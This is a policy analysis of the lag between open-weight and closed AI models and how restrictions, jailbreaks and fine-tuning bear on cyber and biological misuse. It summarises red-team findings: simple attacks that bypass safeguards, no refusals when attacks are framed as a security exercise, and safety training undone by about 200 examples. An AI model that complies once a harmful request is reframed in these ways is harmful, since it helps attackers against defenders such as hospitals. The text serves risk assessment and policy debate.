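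| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | simulated attacks using simple techniques | attackers bypassed the safeguards 64–100% of the time |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | browser attacks presented as a security exercise | no refusals |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. CAISI and SaferAI used different requests, which may explain why CAISI's first result seems to contradict SaferAI's. CAISI made the malicious purpose obvious in its 30 requests. When it gave the same model a technical task with no stated purpose, the model did the work, and an attacker can also leave the purpose out.

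In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the tests measured how readily the model answers, not its knowledge.

The simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues used did not work against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison would deserve more suspicion if it stood alone, but CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI also got open-weight models to do dangerous work with little trouble.

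All these figures are for unmodified models, so they understate how easy misuse is. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. EA Crux Project cites research in which as few as 200 training examples undid a model's safety training. Z.ai says it built in several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but someone running the weights on their own machines can leave those systems out.

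Closed models are not secure either. According to The Next Web, the research group FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of jailbreaks that each work on many different requests. The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards after such a discovery, but nobody can recall published weights.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI has said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A weaker model that cooperates can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. Open-weight models may already be the best that many attackers can get, even though they are months behind closed models in ability.

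### Whether restricting closed models is pointless

Some people conclude that restrictions on closed models are useless or harmful. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers can already use open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and can train them further for attacks. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the developers watch for abuse. He concludes that restrictions mostly hinder defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before release. He wants closed developers to offer their best cyber capabilities widely, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly.

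Restrictions did hurt defenders when closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack on its systems. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* adds that users of another closed model had launched that attack unintentionally. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

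Restrictions are pointless only if the lag in the dangerous skill is close to zero. Even a lag of a few months matters, because AISI wants defenders to use those months to prepare. On 26 June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious actors. But in CAISI's July results, the best open-weight model was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.3's weights came out two months after Uren's article, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's more than four months after, so restricting Mythos still had some value in June. Uren was right, however, that organisations had to prepare immediately.

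Restricting a closed model can also leave a government knowing less about how people use AI. According to Resilient Cyber's *how america talked itself into chinese*, the US export control directive that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June left the capability in the world, removed America's ability to watch people use it, and gave allies a reason to doubt American suppliers. The loss of oversight was probably small among ordinary programmers, since most of those in Hua's study went back to Claude Opus 4.8, another closed model. But America would have lost sight of attackers who moved to open-weight models.

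Mowshowitz objects to a cruder version of the argument, that the release of one capable open-weight model justifies removing the safeguards from an even more capable closed one. Removing them would give attackers the stronger model as well. He also complains that such claims often start from a single impressive benchmark and have repeatedly influenced policy in Washington.

Slowing the development of closed models would shorten the lag unless open developers slowed down by as much. Suppose the lag is six months and closed laboratories delay a dangerous capability by three. If open developers depend on copying closed models, they will also be three months late, and defenders will still have six months to prepare. If open developers work independently, they will reach the capability on their original date, and defenders will have only three months. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends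 more on how much open developers rely on distillation, which is disputed, than on the exact size of the lag.

### Rules for models that trail

The case for leaving open weights unrestricted depends on dangerous capabilities appearing first in closed models, where governments can see them and respond in time. The US telecommunications agency NTIA took this approach in influential advice in July 2024, recommending that the government develop ways to monitor the risks but not immediately restrict open weights, according to EA Crux Project. Policy has changed little since. The White House has a voluntary programme that reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open ones. Moonshot AI did not submit Kimi K3 to the programme's 30-day review, according to Mowshowitz.

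This argument needs the longest lag of the four, because a government has to notice the danger, agree on a rule and enforce it before an open-weight model catches up. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. A lag of four to seven months is far too short for that, and no rule made after that can bring back weights that people have already downloaded.

Trailing the frontier is also the wrong test of safety, because a model can be dangerous without being the best. If closed models became able to do serious damage in April, an open-weight model seven months behind will be able to do the same in November, while still trailing by seven months.

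*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed assume that bad actors won't have the weights, so they fail once open-weight models have the same capability 6 to 12 months later. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a bill can't claim to deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model.

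Governments could avoid the timing problem by writing rules before a capability arrives. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes clear thresholds for open release, stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests tiers that let developers share a model more openly if they have shown that doing so is safe. Either scheme could leave most open-weight models unregulated, and neither would require a forecast of the lag.

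The best argument against such rules is that the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and an American or European threshold would not bind their developers at home. Lambert warns that a country that bans open models will lose its influence over the technology while another country becomes its centre. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Rules might be applied to hosting companies, since models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro are too big for most people to run themselves, but this would not stop a government or a rich criminal group with its own servers.

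Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights lent both sides credibility, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai, which is outside the reach of American law, took precautions voluntarily, but it also treated its own model as a possible danger. Two weeks is far shorter than the months defenders need.

### Matching the measure to the harm

An average score is a poor guide to any of these risks, because it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the dangerous skill. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May, while Barry put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October. The lag in biology could differ from both, so anyone planning for biological risk can't assume that the cyber lag applies. AISI warns that its cyber results can't support conclusions about other capabilities, and Mowshowitz complained in July that testers did not routinely check open-weight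 models for biological risk.

How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Experienced users complain that open-weight models are less robust, and a programmer who has to restart a session loses time. But an attacker who can test an exploit on a private copy of the software loses only a little money on each failed attempt, so a model that works one time in twenty may be good enough. For this kind of harm, the best result from many attempts is more informative than the average.

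In a live network, a failed attempt can give the attacker away. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting defenders who then lock the attacker out:

chance of success before detection = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

On AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and a version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. Given unlimited undetected attempts, both would almost certainly succeed. If each failure had a 30% chance of ending the campaign, Kimi K3 would succeed 27% of the time and Mythos Preview 83%. AISI's July study could not measure this difference because its networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model's unreliability therefore gives well-monitored networks real protection against long operations, but it does very little to prevent work that an attacker can repeat in private.

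Estimates of the lag can also be too long for safety purposes because testers usually don't modify open-weight models before testing them. CAISI switched off the outer filters of closed models for its capability tests but left every model's built-in refusals in place. Leaving them in place probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, since the model refused none of the exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked.

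Further training is a larger concern than refusals. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gains over K3 in agent work came from more post-training of the same base model. Few attackers have Moonshot's skills and computing power, but a government might, and it would only need to improve the model at one kind of task. Defenders who plan around the next official release could then have less time than they expect.
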